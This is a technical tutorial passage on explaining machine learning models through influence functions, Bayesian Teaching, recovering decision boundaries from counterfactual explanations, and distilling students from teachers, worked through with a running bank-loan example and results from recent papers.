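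- ∇L(z_test) converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on the test case.
- 1/n is the weight of a single example in the average loss.

If the result is positive, the loss would rise without z, so z helped the model with the test case.

Suppose the bank chose the loan model's weights of 1 and 2 by hand but learned the threshold of 10 by averaging x1 + 2·x2 over ten past borrowers. Nine of them averaged 8, and the tenth, at (20, 4), had a value of 28. Averaging minimises the squared loss ½(t − v)², where t is the threshold and v is a borrower's value. The tenth borrower's gradient is 10 − 28 = −18, and H is 1.

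The formula also works for outputs other than the loss. The applicant's score falls by 1 when the threshold rises by 1, so removing the tenth borrower should change the score by (1/10) × (−1) × 1 × (−18) = 1.8, from −2 to −0.2. If the bank recalculates the average without that borrower, the threshold drops to 8, and the applicant scores 0 and gets the loan. The estimated score is only 0.2 too low, but it wrongly predicts that the applicant would be refused.

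The tenth borrower earned five times as much as the applicant, so a search for similar cases would not have found them. Knowing that this borrower influenced the model doesn't help the applicant decide what to change. The applicant has to cross the current boundary, which runs through (4, 3) and (6, 2) regardless of which borrowers shaped it.

Koh and Liang also found that the most influential training examples in real models can differ from the most similar ones. When a network correctly classified a photograph of a fish, some of the training images that had helped it most were of dogs.

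They also used influence functions to trace a model's errors to its training data. From the data for a model that predicts hospital readmissions, they removed 20 young children who had not been readmitted. Three of the four young children left had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test data. Its feature weights did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But for a randomly chosen misclassified child, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

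### How well the estimates match retraining

Koh and Liang checked their estimates of a training example's influence by retraining the model without that example. The estimated and measured effects matched closely for logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution. The correlation was 0.86 for a small neural network, but in that test they continued training the existing network without the example instead of starting again.

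Later tests were less favourable. According to *IMU* (2025), Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates for deep networks often fail to predict the effects of retraining, and that their accuracy depends on the network's depth, width and regularisation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) names two of the formula's assumptions as large sources of error: that training has reached an optimal solution, which is rarely true of neural networks, and that retraining would start from the finished model. Bae and colleagues showed that influence functions instead approximate what happens if one makes the finished model worse on the example while keeping its weights and outputs close to what they were. They consider this good enough for explanation.

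*MAGIC* (2025) avoids both assumptions by differentiating through the entire training run, and predicts almost exactly how the output changes with the training data. One such calculation can predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, but only on one output, and it takes about as much compute as training the model (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). The standard check is to add up the scores of the examples in a subset and compare the total with the result of retraining. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for these methods, does this over hundreds of training runs.

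The near-perfect match holds for retraining runs that, as in *MathaMAGICal* (2026), resume from a saved state and keep the data in the same order, because the scores predict the results of this kind of retraining. Training involves chance, so a fresh run gives a somewhat different model even on the same data. The scores therefore show what an example did in one training run, which may differ from its average effect across runs. The study also found that the scores' validity depends on how the model was set up for training.

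MAGIC is hard to scale to many outputs, so Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used small language models to test three approximations that need less computation. They trained one model on the full training data and another on the same data without any sentences that had a certain grammatical pattern. They then looked at test sentences that only the first model got right, for which the removed sentences must have mattered. They did the same for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

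If influence functions work, the sentences that made the difference should rank near the top. For phrases such as "There are few cars", they made up as much as 86% of the ten most influential sentences. In the model with the most training data, the best result was 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and 35% for facts. BM25, a text-search formula based on matching words, found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that results elsewhere also conflict, with BM25 ahead on some benchmarks and behind on others.

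A low percentage does not necessarily mean the estimates are wrong. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for the reflexive, and the model may have learned from them. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without those sentences, but they cite a similar experiment by Dai and colleagues. There, for 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences from outside the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

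### Bayesian Teaching

Bayesian Teaching chooses examples for their effect on the person who sees them. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the rule as

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) · P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) · P(x′)

Θ is what the user should come to believe, for instance that the model rejects a certain applicant, and x is a candidate set of examples. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that a simulated learner comes to believe Θ after seeing x. P(x) is any prior preference among the sets, such as for small ones. The sum runs over all candidate sets, so the probabilities of choosing them add up to 1.

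Suppose we want a learner to predict the refusal of the applicant at (4, 2), and can show the learner one refused and one approved applicant as examples. The learner expects the applicant at (4, 2) to be treated like the nearer example, and is more confident when the difference in distance is larger. We weight each example by e^(−d²/2), where d is its distance from (4, 2).

| Refused | Approved | Probability that the learner predicts refusal |
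|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (6, 3) | 0.88 |
| (6, 1) | (4, 3) | 0.12 |

With no prior preference, Bayesian Teaching picks the first pair with a probability of 0.88. Both pairs correctly show the decisions of the bank's model, but this learner would draw the wrong conclusion from the second pair, even though it contains a point on the decision boundary. The choice therefore depends on the simulated learner, and Yang, Folke and Shafto warn that an inaccurate one leads to unreliable and confusing explanations.

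In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tried the method on 631 people. Each participant saw 150 photographs and guessed which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", an image classifier had chosen for each one. The classifier was wrong about 100 of the photographs and right about 50. The simulated learner was a version of the same classifier, ResNet-50.

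The 15 conditions used different combinations of labels, examples and saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight the important parts of an image. Participants in the conditions with examples saw two training images from each category. Some got helpful sets, from which the simulated learner would predict the classifier's answer with a probability above 0.8. Others got sets that ranged evenly from misleading to helpful.

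The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer, without any explanation and with the full one (helpful examples and saliency maps).

| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Without an explanation, people seem to have named what they saw themselves and assumed the classifier would agree.

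The examples probably contributed little to the improvement. Across all conditions, showing examples made no significant difference. Helpful sets of examples did better than mixed sets, but only on photographs that the classifier got right. The saliency maps, rather than the examples, helped people notice errors, but they also made people doubt correct answers.

Whether the full explanation helps overall depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If the percentages in the table carried over to other mixes of photographs, the explanation would improve people's predictions only when the classifier is wrong more than about 36% of the time. If the classifier were right 90% of the time, people would correctly predict 80% of its answers without the explanation and 75% with it.

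## How much of the decision boundary can a set of counterfactuals recover?

If a model has a single feature, its decision boundary may be a single number, which two well-chosen examples can closely bracket. Suppose every applicant has two years of credit history, so the loan model approves any income of 60,000 or more. A refusal at 59,900 and an approval at 60,000 narrow the threshold down to a range of 100.

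*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways to learn a threshold between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.001. A learner who sees the answers to random inputs needs about 1,000 examples, because n random points lie about 1/n apart. A learner who chooses each query to halve the remaining interval needs about ten. If a teacher who knows the threshold picks the examples, two are enough, one on each side, however small the permitted error. A bank that gives out closest counterfactuals is in the same position as this teacher, since it can consult its own model.

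The two examples are enough only for a learner who already assumes that there is a single threshold. Without any assumption about the shape of the rule, a learner can't infer the answer for a third input from the first two. Suppose the bank also refused every income above 200,000. The answers at 59,900 and 60,000 would not change, but a learner who assumed a single threshold would wrongly expect an approval at 250,000.

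The recovered boundary also depends on how the learner draws it from the examples. A hard-margin support vector machine puts a flat boundary where it leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Zhu and colleagues note that two examples can teach it any flat boundary, in any number of dimensions, as long as the boundary cuts the segment between them in half at a right angle. For the loan model, a refusal at (4, 2) and an approval at (4.8, 3.6) would work. Their midpoint is (4.4, 2.8), so the learner finds the correct boundary, x1 + 2·x2 = 10. But if the approved example is the closest counterfactual, (4.4, 2.8), the learner puts the boundary halfway there, at x1 + 2·x2 = 9, which is wrong even though both labels are correct.

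### Flat boundaries

If the learner knows that (4.4, 2.8) is the closest counterfactual, it can use the right-angle rule from earlier to find the correct line from the same two points. Knowing this tells the learner that the second point lies on the boundary rather than somewhere beyond it.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one closest counterfactual is enough to recover the decision boundary of a linear model with any number of features. This includes logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability without changing the order of the applicants. The distance measure must be smooth, like Euclidean distance. With Manhattan distance, which is not smooth, the paper's method needs p + 1 counterfactuals for a model with p features.

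In the loan model, the closest counterfactual to (4, 2) by Manhattan distance is (4, 3), so the bank refuses everyone less than one unit from (4, 2). Those applicants fill a diamond with corners at (3, 2), (5, 2), (4, 1) and (4, 3). The boundary touches the top corner without cutting into the diamond, but so does every line through (4, 3) with a slope between −1 and 1. The true slope is −0.5, but this counterfactual isn't enough to determine it.

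A second counterfactual determines the line only if it differs from the first. The applicant at (4, 1) would also receive (4, 3), which adds no information. The applicant at (6, 1) would receive (6, 2), and (4, 3) and (6, 2) together fix the line. With more features, wasted queries are harder to avoid by eye. Otto and colleagues use the first counterfactual to find the direction in which counterfactuals move, then pick p inputs whose counterfactuals cannot all fall on a flat surface with fewer dimensions than the boundary. Recovering the boundary of a model with 100 features takes 101 counterfactuals, compared with one under Euclidean distance.

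A bank might instead give out robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough past the boundary that a small change in the applicant's figures won't undo the approval. If outsiders know this safety margin, they can still recover the whole linear model from the counterfactuals. Otto and colleagues show that this takes twice as many queries, because each robust counterfactual must be paired with an ordinary query.

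If we know that the model is linear, we can also infer something about other inputs from ordinary answers. If the bank refuses (4, 2) and approves (5, 3), it must refuse (3, 1) too, because the three points lie on a straight line and a linear score that rises from (4, 2) to (5, 3) must fall from (4, 2) to (3, 1). But ordinary answers can only narrow down where the boundary lies, whereas a closest counterfactual gives a point on it.

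### Curved boundaries

Dissanayake and Dutta asked how many counterfactuals it takes to recover a boundary that is not flat. Their first result covers models with a smooth boundary and a convex approved region, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside the region. Each closest counterfactual then gives a tangent plane, and the whole approved region lies on one side of it. The n planes from n counterfactuals together enclose the region in a flat-sided shape called a polytope. The reconstructed model approves everything inside the polytope.

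Take a model with two features that approves exactly the points inside a circle of radius 1. For any refused point, the closest counterfactual is on the circle, in the direction of the centre, and the tangent there is one side of a polygon around the circle. The reconstruction makes mistakes only in the polygon's corners, where it approves points that the model refuses. If the tangents are evenly spaced, the corners have the following area as a share of the circle:

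| Counterfactuals | Area wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| 4 | 27% |
| 8 | 5.5% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

For large n, doubling the number of counterfactuals cuts the error to about a quarter, so the error falls as n⁻². Dissanayake and Dutta prove the general version for random queries. With n counterfactuals and d features, the expected error falls as

n^(−2/(d−1))

The error here is the share of inputs, drawn evenly from the whole input space, on which the reconstruction and the model disagree. To halve it, one has to multiply the number of counterfactuals by 2^((d−1)/2):

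| Features | Counterfactuals needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as many |
| 3 | 2 times |
| 11 | 32 times |
| 21 | about 1,000 times |
| 101 | about 10¹⁵ times |

This result implies that nobody could map a smoothly curved boundary with 101 features in full detail. The problem may be less severe in practice. The rate describes how fast the error shrinks once n is large, but not how large the error is to begin with. If the boundary curves only slightly, the error is small after a few counterfactuals, and if it is flat, there is no error after the first. The theorem also gives every possible input equal weight, whereas real applicants occupy a small part of the input space, and a student can do well by predicting the model's decisions correctly for them.

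The convexity assumption is harder to defend. If the approved region has a dent, a tangent plane can cut off inputs the model approves, and the polytope argument fails.

### Neural networks with many flat pieces

Dissanayake and Dutta then consider a more realistic class of models, neural networks with ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of them computes a function made up of linear pieces, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces joined at angles and need not be convex. As in the loan model, one closest counterfactual on a flat piece reveals the direction of that piece, so the question is how many random queries it takes to get a closest counterfactual on every piece.

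The proof divides the input space into a grid of small cubes with sides of length ε, fine enough to treat the boundary inside each cube as flat. Reconstruction succeeds if every cube that the boundary passes through contains at least one counterfactual. The probability of this is at least

1 − k(ε) · (1 − v\*(ε))ⁿ

- n is the number of random queries, spread evenly over the input space.
- k(ε) is the number of cubes that the boundary passes through. A more complicated boundary usually passes through more of them.
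- v\*(ε) describes the cube that is hardest to hit. Each cube has a set of inputs whose closest counterfactual falls in it, and v\* is the volume of the smallest such set, as a share of the input space.

One random query misses the hardest cube with probability 1 − v\*, and n queries all miss it with probability (1 − v\*)ⁿ. No other cube is more likely to stay empty, so the probability that at least one of the k cubes stays empty is at most k(1 − v\*)ⁿ.

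Suppose the boundary passes through 20 cubes and the hardest one has a v\* of 1%. After 200 queries, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. It guarantees a success probability of 64% after 400 queries and 98% after 700. With ten times as many cubes and the same v\*, the same guarantee would take only about 230 more queries. But if v\* were 0.1%, it would take ten times as many queries. The hard parts of a boundary are therefore those that few queries lead to. For example, if a narrow wedge of refusals extends into the approved region, only inputs inside the wedge have their closest counterfactual on its sides. Both k and v\* depend on the model, and an outsider doesn't know either in advance.

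A linear model's boundary is a single flat piece, and every query leads to it. Setting k and v\* to 1 gives a probability of 1 after one query, which agrees with the loan example.

Decision trees need a different method because their scores jump at the boundary. According to Otto and colleagues, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs trees exactly from counterfactuals, with guarantees on the number of queries. The method relies on knowing that the model is a tree, much as finding a threshold from two examples relies on knowing that there is only one threshold.

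### When a student treats counterfactuals as ordinary examples

Outsiders seldom know the model's form, so they usually train a student on whatever information they have about the teacher's predictions. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs did this with counterfactuals in *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). They trained the student on the original inputs, labelled with the teacher's predictions, and added the counterfactuals as ordinary examples of their class.

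Training a student on counterfactuals labelled "approved" tends to put the boundary in the wrong place, for the same reason that the support vector machine arrived at x1 + 2·x2 = 9. Training pushes the student's probability of approval towards 1 for every example with that label. This is harmless for applicants far above the threshold, but the teacher gives a counterfactual on the boundary a probability of only about 0.5. The student can raise its own probability there only by moving its boundary towards the refused applicants. Dissanayake and Dutta call this decision boundary shift.

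The shift is worst when only refused applicants get counterfactuals, which is the usual case because a bank has little reason to tell successful applicants how they could have failed. Counterfactuals for successful applicants would be labelled "refused" and would push the boundary the other way. In the loan model, the approved applicant at (4.8, 3.6) has the same closest counterfactual as the refused applicant at (4, 2), namely (4.4, 2.8). A support vector machine trained only on the approved applicant and this point, labelled "refused", would place its boundary at x1 + 2·x2 = 11. With counterfactuals from both sides, the two errors would roughly cancel.

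Dissanayake and Dutta correct the shift with a modified loss, in a method called the Counterfactual Clamping Attack. Ordinary examples keep the usual cross-entropy loss. A counterfactual gets a target of 0.5 instead of 1, and its loss is zero as soon as the student's probability of approval reaches 0.5. If the student gives a counterfactual the probability p, its loss is

−½·ln p − ½·ln(1 − p) − ln 2 if p is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

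The term ln 2 makes the loss start from zero at p = 0.5.

| Student's probability of approval | Loss as an ordinary approval | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |

Under the ordinary loss, a student whose boundary is exactly right still has a loss of 0.69 on each counterfactual, and moving the boundary can reduce it. Moving the boundary from that position does not reduce the modified loss. Training on the refused applicants also lowers the probabilities around them, which keeps the boundary from drifting far towards them.

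There is also a theoretical reason to make the student and teacher agree at the counterfactuals. Suppose the teacher's score can change at a rate of at most γ, and the student's at a rate of at most γ′. Any input in one of the small cubes is at most √d·ε away from a counterfactual in the same cube. If the two scores are equal at that counterfactual, they can differ by at most √d·ε·(γ + γ′) at the input. This limit shrinks with ε, so the student has to follow the teacher more closely near the boundary when the counterfactuals fill a finer grid.

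Dissanayake and Dutta tested the loss on four datasets covering income, reoffending, credit-card default and home-equity credit. With 400 queries, students trained with the modified loss agreed with the teacher on roughly 94% to 99% of held-out cases, compared with around 90% for students that treated counterfactuals as ordinary approvals. Dissanayake and Dutta have since published a journal article, *Foundations of Efficient Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), and extended their project to distilling language models.

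A later test, in *RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026), found much lower fidelity for both methods. It used smaller samples, typically 100 inputs from each class, and allowed no queries during training. With neural networks as teachers, treating counterfactuals as ordinary approvals gave a fidelity of 42% to 46% on data about reoffending, home-equity credit and house prices. The modified loss reached 64% to 77%. A student that always gave the teacher's more common answer would match the teacher at least 50% of the time, so on these datasets the ordinary treatment was worse than ignoring the input. The two papers differ in too many respects to show how much of the gap comes from the number of queries, but the modified loss was usually better in both.

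A student can have high fidelity even when its boundary is in the wrong place. If it puts the loan boundary at 9 instead of 10, it misclassifies all the applicants in between but no others. If these are 5% of all applicants, its fidelity is still 95%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured fidelity separately on inputs where the teacher's probability was within 0.05 of the threshold.

### Counterfactuals that look natural

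The modified loss assumes that counterfactuals lie close to the boundary, but those that people receive often lie well beyond it, because the bank may have required them to be plausible or to leave some features unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher scored many counterfactuals from several common methods well above the threshold.

If the bank responds to the refused applicant at (4, 2) with the nearest approved case from its files, an applicant at (5, 3), the counterfactual is correct and certainly plausible. But someone who mistakes it for the closest possible counterfactual and draws a line through it at a right angle to the step from (4, 2) gets x1 + x2 = 8. This line misclassifies both (8, 0), whom the bank refuses, and (0, 5), whom the bank approves.

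Dissanayake and Dutta compared sources of counterfactuals on the home-equity data, with 100 and 200 queries. Fidelity was lower with the realistic counterfactuals that C-CHVAE generates, but real cases from the data worked as well as the closest counterfactuals. Plausible counterfactuals therefore do not always reduce fidelity.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on income data, with a neural network as the teacher. They also tested their own method, RECAST, which does not assume that counterfactuals lie on the boundary. It builds one prototype for each class, which is a distribution of points rather than a single example. Each prototype blends the inputs in that class with the counterfactuals. If the counterfactuals are equally far from both classes, they get a third of the weight in each prototype. RECAST assigns a new input to the class of the nearer prototype. The table shows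 each student's fidelity.

| Source of counterfactuals | Ordinary approvals | Modified loss | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest change | 79% | 89% | 91% |
| DiCE | 93% | 90% | 92% |
| ROAR (should survive changes to the model) | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Nearest real case | 71% | 84% | 92% |
| C-CHVAE | 36% | 82% | 92% |

With the modified loss, fidelity fell from 89% for the smallest changes to 82% for C-CHVAE, and the real cases also did worse. DiCE is an exception to the pattern because its counterfactuals worked best when treated as ordinary approvals. RECAST did about equally well with all five sources.

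The examples that reveal most about a boundary may therefore not be the ones that look most natural to a user. An applicant may well prefer (5, 3), which a real person has achieved, to the odd-looking (4.4, 2.8), but only the second shows where the bank's decision changes. RECAST's results suggest that a student can make up for much of this lost information if it treats counterfactuals as uncertain evidence. However, it recovers the teacher's answers on typical inputs, and Zhao and colleagues point out that many different boundaries can fit the same limited set of answers and one-sided counterfactuals.

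Counterfactuals help most when queries are scarce. Zhao and colleagues compared RECAST with students that received only ordinary answers, and RECAST's advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. A simple student was good enough when it had enough ordinary answers near the boundary.

The same methods that let an auditor check a bank's model from outside also let a competitor copy it.

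## What does training a student reveal about its teacher?

The students in the previous section learned from a teacher's decisions and counterfactuals. Someone who can also see the teacher's probabilities can train a student to reproduce them, which is called distillation. Distillation was originally meant to replace a large model with a small one that needs less computation, but it can also help explain the large model. People can read the student in place of the teacher if it is simple enough. Even when students are too complex to read, one can train several on different examples and see which examples make a student match the teacher most closely.

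### The distillation loss

In its usual form, distillation minimises

CE(y, p_s) + λ · KL(p_t ‖ p_s)

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives the correct label y a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities p_t and the student's probabilities p_s, and λ sets its weight:

KL(p_t ‖ p_s) = Σ p_t(c) · ln(p_t(c) / p_s(c))

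The sum runs over the classes c. The divergence is 0 when the two models give every class the same probability, and positive otherwise. A researcher who only wants the student to match the teacher can drop the first term, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues did in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021).

Suppose the bank's model turns its score s into a probability of approval, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The applicant at (4, 2), with a score of −2, gets 0.12. The table compares three students on this applicant.

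| Student's probability of approval | Loss against the label "refused" | Divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.12 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

All three students refuse the applicant, as the bank's model does. Training on the label alone favours the first student, which is far more certain than the bank's model, while training on the probability favours the second.

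For a linear model, a few probabilities are enough to recover the whole formula. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that a linear teacher with m features has m + 1 unknown numbers, so its scores on m + 1 suitable examples determine all of them. The loan model has two features, so three applicants are enough, as long as they don't lie on one straight line, in which case the equations would have more than one solution. Applicants at (4, 2), (5, 2) and (4, 3) have probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.5, which correspond to scores of −2, −1 and 0. So 10,000 more in income adds 1 to the score, a year of credit history adds 2, and the constant must be −10. The labels of the same three applicants (refused, refused, approved) fit countless other formulas.

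Large networks often give their training examples probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which provide a student with little more information than labels would. Researchers commonly address this by dividing both models' scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. For example, applicants with scores of −8 and −12 both have a probability of approval close to 0. At a temperature of 4, their probabilities are 0.12 and 0.05, so a student can learn the difference. Stanton and colleagues found that a temperature of 4 worked well for networks that had fitted their training images almost perfectly.

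### Students that people can read

TREPAN, a method from the 1990s, queries a neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, usually about one feature at a time, so a person can follow the path from an input to the tree's prediction.

A tree of this kind can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes, so it has to approximate the bank's slanted line with a staircase. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over incomes from 0 to 100,000 and credit histories from 0 to 5 years. A tree with three questions could first split applicants at 2.5 years of credit history, then approve those above the split from an income of 25,000 and those below it from 75,000. More questions make the steps smaller:

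| Questions in the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 19 | 97.5% |
| 49 | 99% |

Someone who reads the three-question tree learns correctly that income and credit history both help an applicant. They would also conclude, wrongly, that an applicant with two years of credit history needs an income of 75,000, when 60,000 is enough, and that the bank treats 2.5 years as a turning point. Both mistakes come from the student's tree form. The 49-question tree is much closer to the bank's model, but it is harder to read than the bank's own formula.

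Soft decision trees replace each yes-or-no split with a probability of taking each branch, and a split can weigh several features together. One such split, with weights of 1 and 2, reproduces the loan model exactly. But with hundreds of features, every split has hundreds of weights, which makes the tree much harder to read.

Stanton and colleagues note that researchers have tried to transfer what a large network has learned into a more readable model for tasks such as medical diagnosis and detecting sentiment in text. They consider high fidelity crucial for this. Even when fidelity is high, a rule taken from the student is only a hypothesis about the teacher. In the loan example, one query at (6, 2) would refute the rule about 75,000.

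### Replacing half the examples with counterfactuals

A student can also be used to measure what a set of examples conveys, and the student then doesn't need to be interpretable. This involves training two students in the same way on different sets with the same number of examples, then comparing the results. A later section covers using students to grade explanations in this way.

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether counterfactuals teach a student more than ordinary examples do when language models are distilled with very little data. One student received k ordinary texts, with k between 8 and 512. The other received k/2 ordinary texts and a counterfactual for each. GPT-4o proposed the edits, such as changing "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie", and the researchers kept those that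 flipped the teacher's answer. This second student trained on each original and its counterfactual together, with opposite labels and the teacher's probabilities for both.

The paper also plots the boundaries for a toy dataset with two features. A student trained on ten points and their ten counterfactuals learned a boundary visibly closer to the teacher's than a student trained on 20 ordinary points did.

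### How much an example near the boundary can tell

Hamman and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect an improvement. The first concerns logistic regression and uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of data pins down a model's parameters. An example x, to which the teacher gives the probability p, adds

p(1 − p) · xxᵀ

The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the decision boundary, where p is 0.5, and only 0.0475 where p is 0.95. If labels are sampled from the teacher's probabilities, a label that is almost certain in advance provides little information. The weight also matters when the student learns from the probabilities themselves. For small errors, the divergence is about ½ · p(1 − p) times the squared error in the score, so the same error adds about five times as much to the divergence on the boundary as where p is 0.95.

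From this, the paper derives that replacing half of the examples with counterfactuals brings the student's parameters closer to the teacher's. The proof assumes that counterfactuals and ordinary examples have about the same average xxᵀ, so that only the weights differ. That cannot be true of points exactly on a linear boundary. If the bank multiplies its whole score by ten, as in the first section, then (4, 3), (6, 2) and (4.4, 2.8) still score 0 and still have a probability of 0.5. A student that sees only such points can find the direction of the boundary, but it cannot find out how steeply the bank's confidence changes on either side. An example's information about the steepness is p(1 − p) · s²:

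| Teacher's probability | Score | Weight p(1 − p) | Information about steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.88 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.0475 | 0.41 |

Replacing half of the ordinary examples with points on the boundary leaves the student with about half as much information about the steepness, and its total error could go up or down. Keeping some ordinary examples, as Hamman and colleagues do, is therefore necessary even in the simplest case.

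The counterfactuals in the experiments also probably do not have a weight near 0.25. A sentiment classifier likely assigns about as much confidence to its label for "I hated the movie" as to its label for "I loved the movie", and the procedure checks only that the label flips. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that prompting a language model does not guarantee finding the closest counterfactual.

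### A bound on the distance between the boundaries

The second argument covers nonlinear models. It concerns the Hausdorff distance between the two decision boundaries, which is the furthest that any point on either boundary lies from the other boundary. The theorem has three premises:

- Each example is at most α away from its counterfactual.
- The student gives exactly the teacher's probabilities for both.
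- Every point on either boundary is within ε of a place where the line between some example and its counterfactual crosses that boundary.

The Hausdorff distance is then at most α + ε. Every point on the teacher's boundary is within ε of a place where the line between some pair crosses that boundary. The student's answer also changes between the two ends of that line, so the student's boundary crosses it too. The line is at most α long, so the two crossings are at most α apart, and the original point is at most α + ε from the student's boundary. The same argument works from the student's boundary to the teacher's.

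The problem is the third premise. Suppose a flat piece of boundary measures one unit in every direction, and we place crossings on it 0.2 apart. With two features, the boundary is a line and needs five pairs. With three features it needs 25, and with eleven it needs almost ten million. Hamman and colleagues treat a text as a point with one coordinate for each number in each token's embedding, which makes thousands of dimensions, and their smallest training set has four pairs. ε must be very large in that case, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Recovering a curved boundary took so many counterfactuals in the previous section for much the same reason.

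The premise also requires the pairs to cover the student's own boundary, and the pairs alone are not enough to confirm this. A student that copies the bank's formula but refuses everyone with an income above 200,000 would match the bank on every pair with lower incomes. But part of its boundary would be far from all of those pairs, so the theorem excludes this student by assumption.

### Results with 8 and 512 examples

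The theory guarantees little, so the case for counterfactuals rests mainly on experiments with six text datasets. The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa students with 44 million parameters on two sets of reviews, averaged over five runs. The teacher was a larger DeBERTa model trained on the full datasets.

| Reviews | Examples | Ordinary only | Half counterfactuals | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
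| Amazon Polarity | 8 | 67.1% | 75.8% | 86.7% |
| Amazon Polarity | 512 | 84.6% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| IMDB | 8 | 71.4% | 83.5% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 512 | 91.7% | 91.3% | 93.8% |

With eight examples, the counterfactuals helped a lot, though individual runs varied by several points. With 512 examples, they made little difference on these two datasets, and on a set of tweets accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.4%. The student with counterfactuals needed only half as many labelled texts in each case.

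These figures measure accuracy on the task, not fidelity, but they limit what the fidelity can be. With two classes, the student and teacher disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If both accuracy figures come from the same test reviews, the fidelity of the IMDB student with four counterfactuals is between 77.3% and 89.7%, compared with 65.2% to 77.6% for the student with ordinary examples only. The counterfactuals therefore almost certainly raised fidelity on IMDB. On Amazon Polarity, the ranges are 63% to 89% and 54% to 80%, which overlap too much to show whether the counterfactuals raised fidelity.

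A student can also become more accurate without learning more about the teacher. When Hamman and colleagues trained some students without the teacher's probabilities, accuracy fell substantially, and the advantage of counterfactuals shrank but did not vanish. Part of that advantage must therefore have another source. One possible source is GPT-4o, which has already learned what makes a review negative. A pair of reviews that differ in one word trains the student to focus on that word, whether or not the teacher relies on it much.

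### When examples near the boundary make a student worse

*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) tested whether ordinary examples near the boundary could replace counterfactuals, as they might if examples there carry the most information. The models read a passage and answered a question about it, and students trained on these ordinary examples got worse.

This task has no list of classes, so the researchers replaced the distance to the boundary with the margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the teacher's two most likely next tokens, averaged over the answer. A small margin means that the two tokens were, on average, about equally likely. The researchers sorted the examples of five datasets by margin into three groups and trained students on 100 examples from each group. They scored the students by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale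 from 0 to 100. Students trained on the smallest-margin examples averaged 66, compared with 72 to 73 for the other two groups.

This is consistent with the formula for Fisher information, which assumes a linear teacher and a student of the same form. When a large language model is uncertain about a question, the question may be ambiguous or the model's answer may be wrong, and 100 such questions could be a poor sample of the task. The paper does not establish which of these explanations is right.

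Kehelella and Dutta addressed this by pairing each small-margin example with a counterfactual. GPT-4o-mini chose an alternative answer of the same kind, such as another person or date, and edited the passage to support it. An edited passage is useful only if the teacher follows it, and some teachers often didn't. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the larger of the two teachers gave exactly the right answer 73% of the time with the original passages but only 31% of the time with edited ones, which may be because it was answering from memory. Kehelella and Dutta therefore kept a counterfactual only if the teacher gave the new answer and the edited passage made that answer much more probable than the question alone did. Students generally did better with this filter than without it.

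The main comparison kept the total number of examples equal, between 16 and 256. With T5 models and standard distillation, it gave these averages:

| | Small-margin examples only | Half counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against the correct answers | 66.4 | 69.3 |
| F1 between student and teacher | 68.5 | 71.5 |

The second row shows how closely the student's answers match the teacher's, a measure that Hamman and colleagues did not report. The counterfactuals brought students' answers modestly closer to their teacher's.

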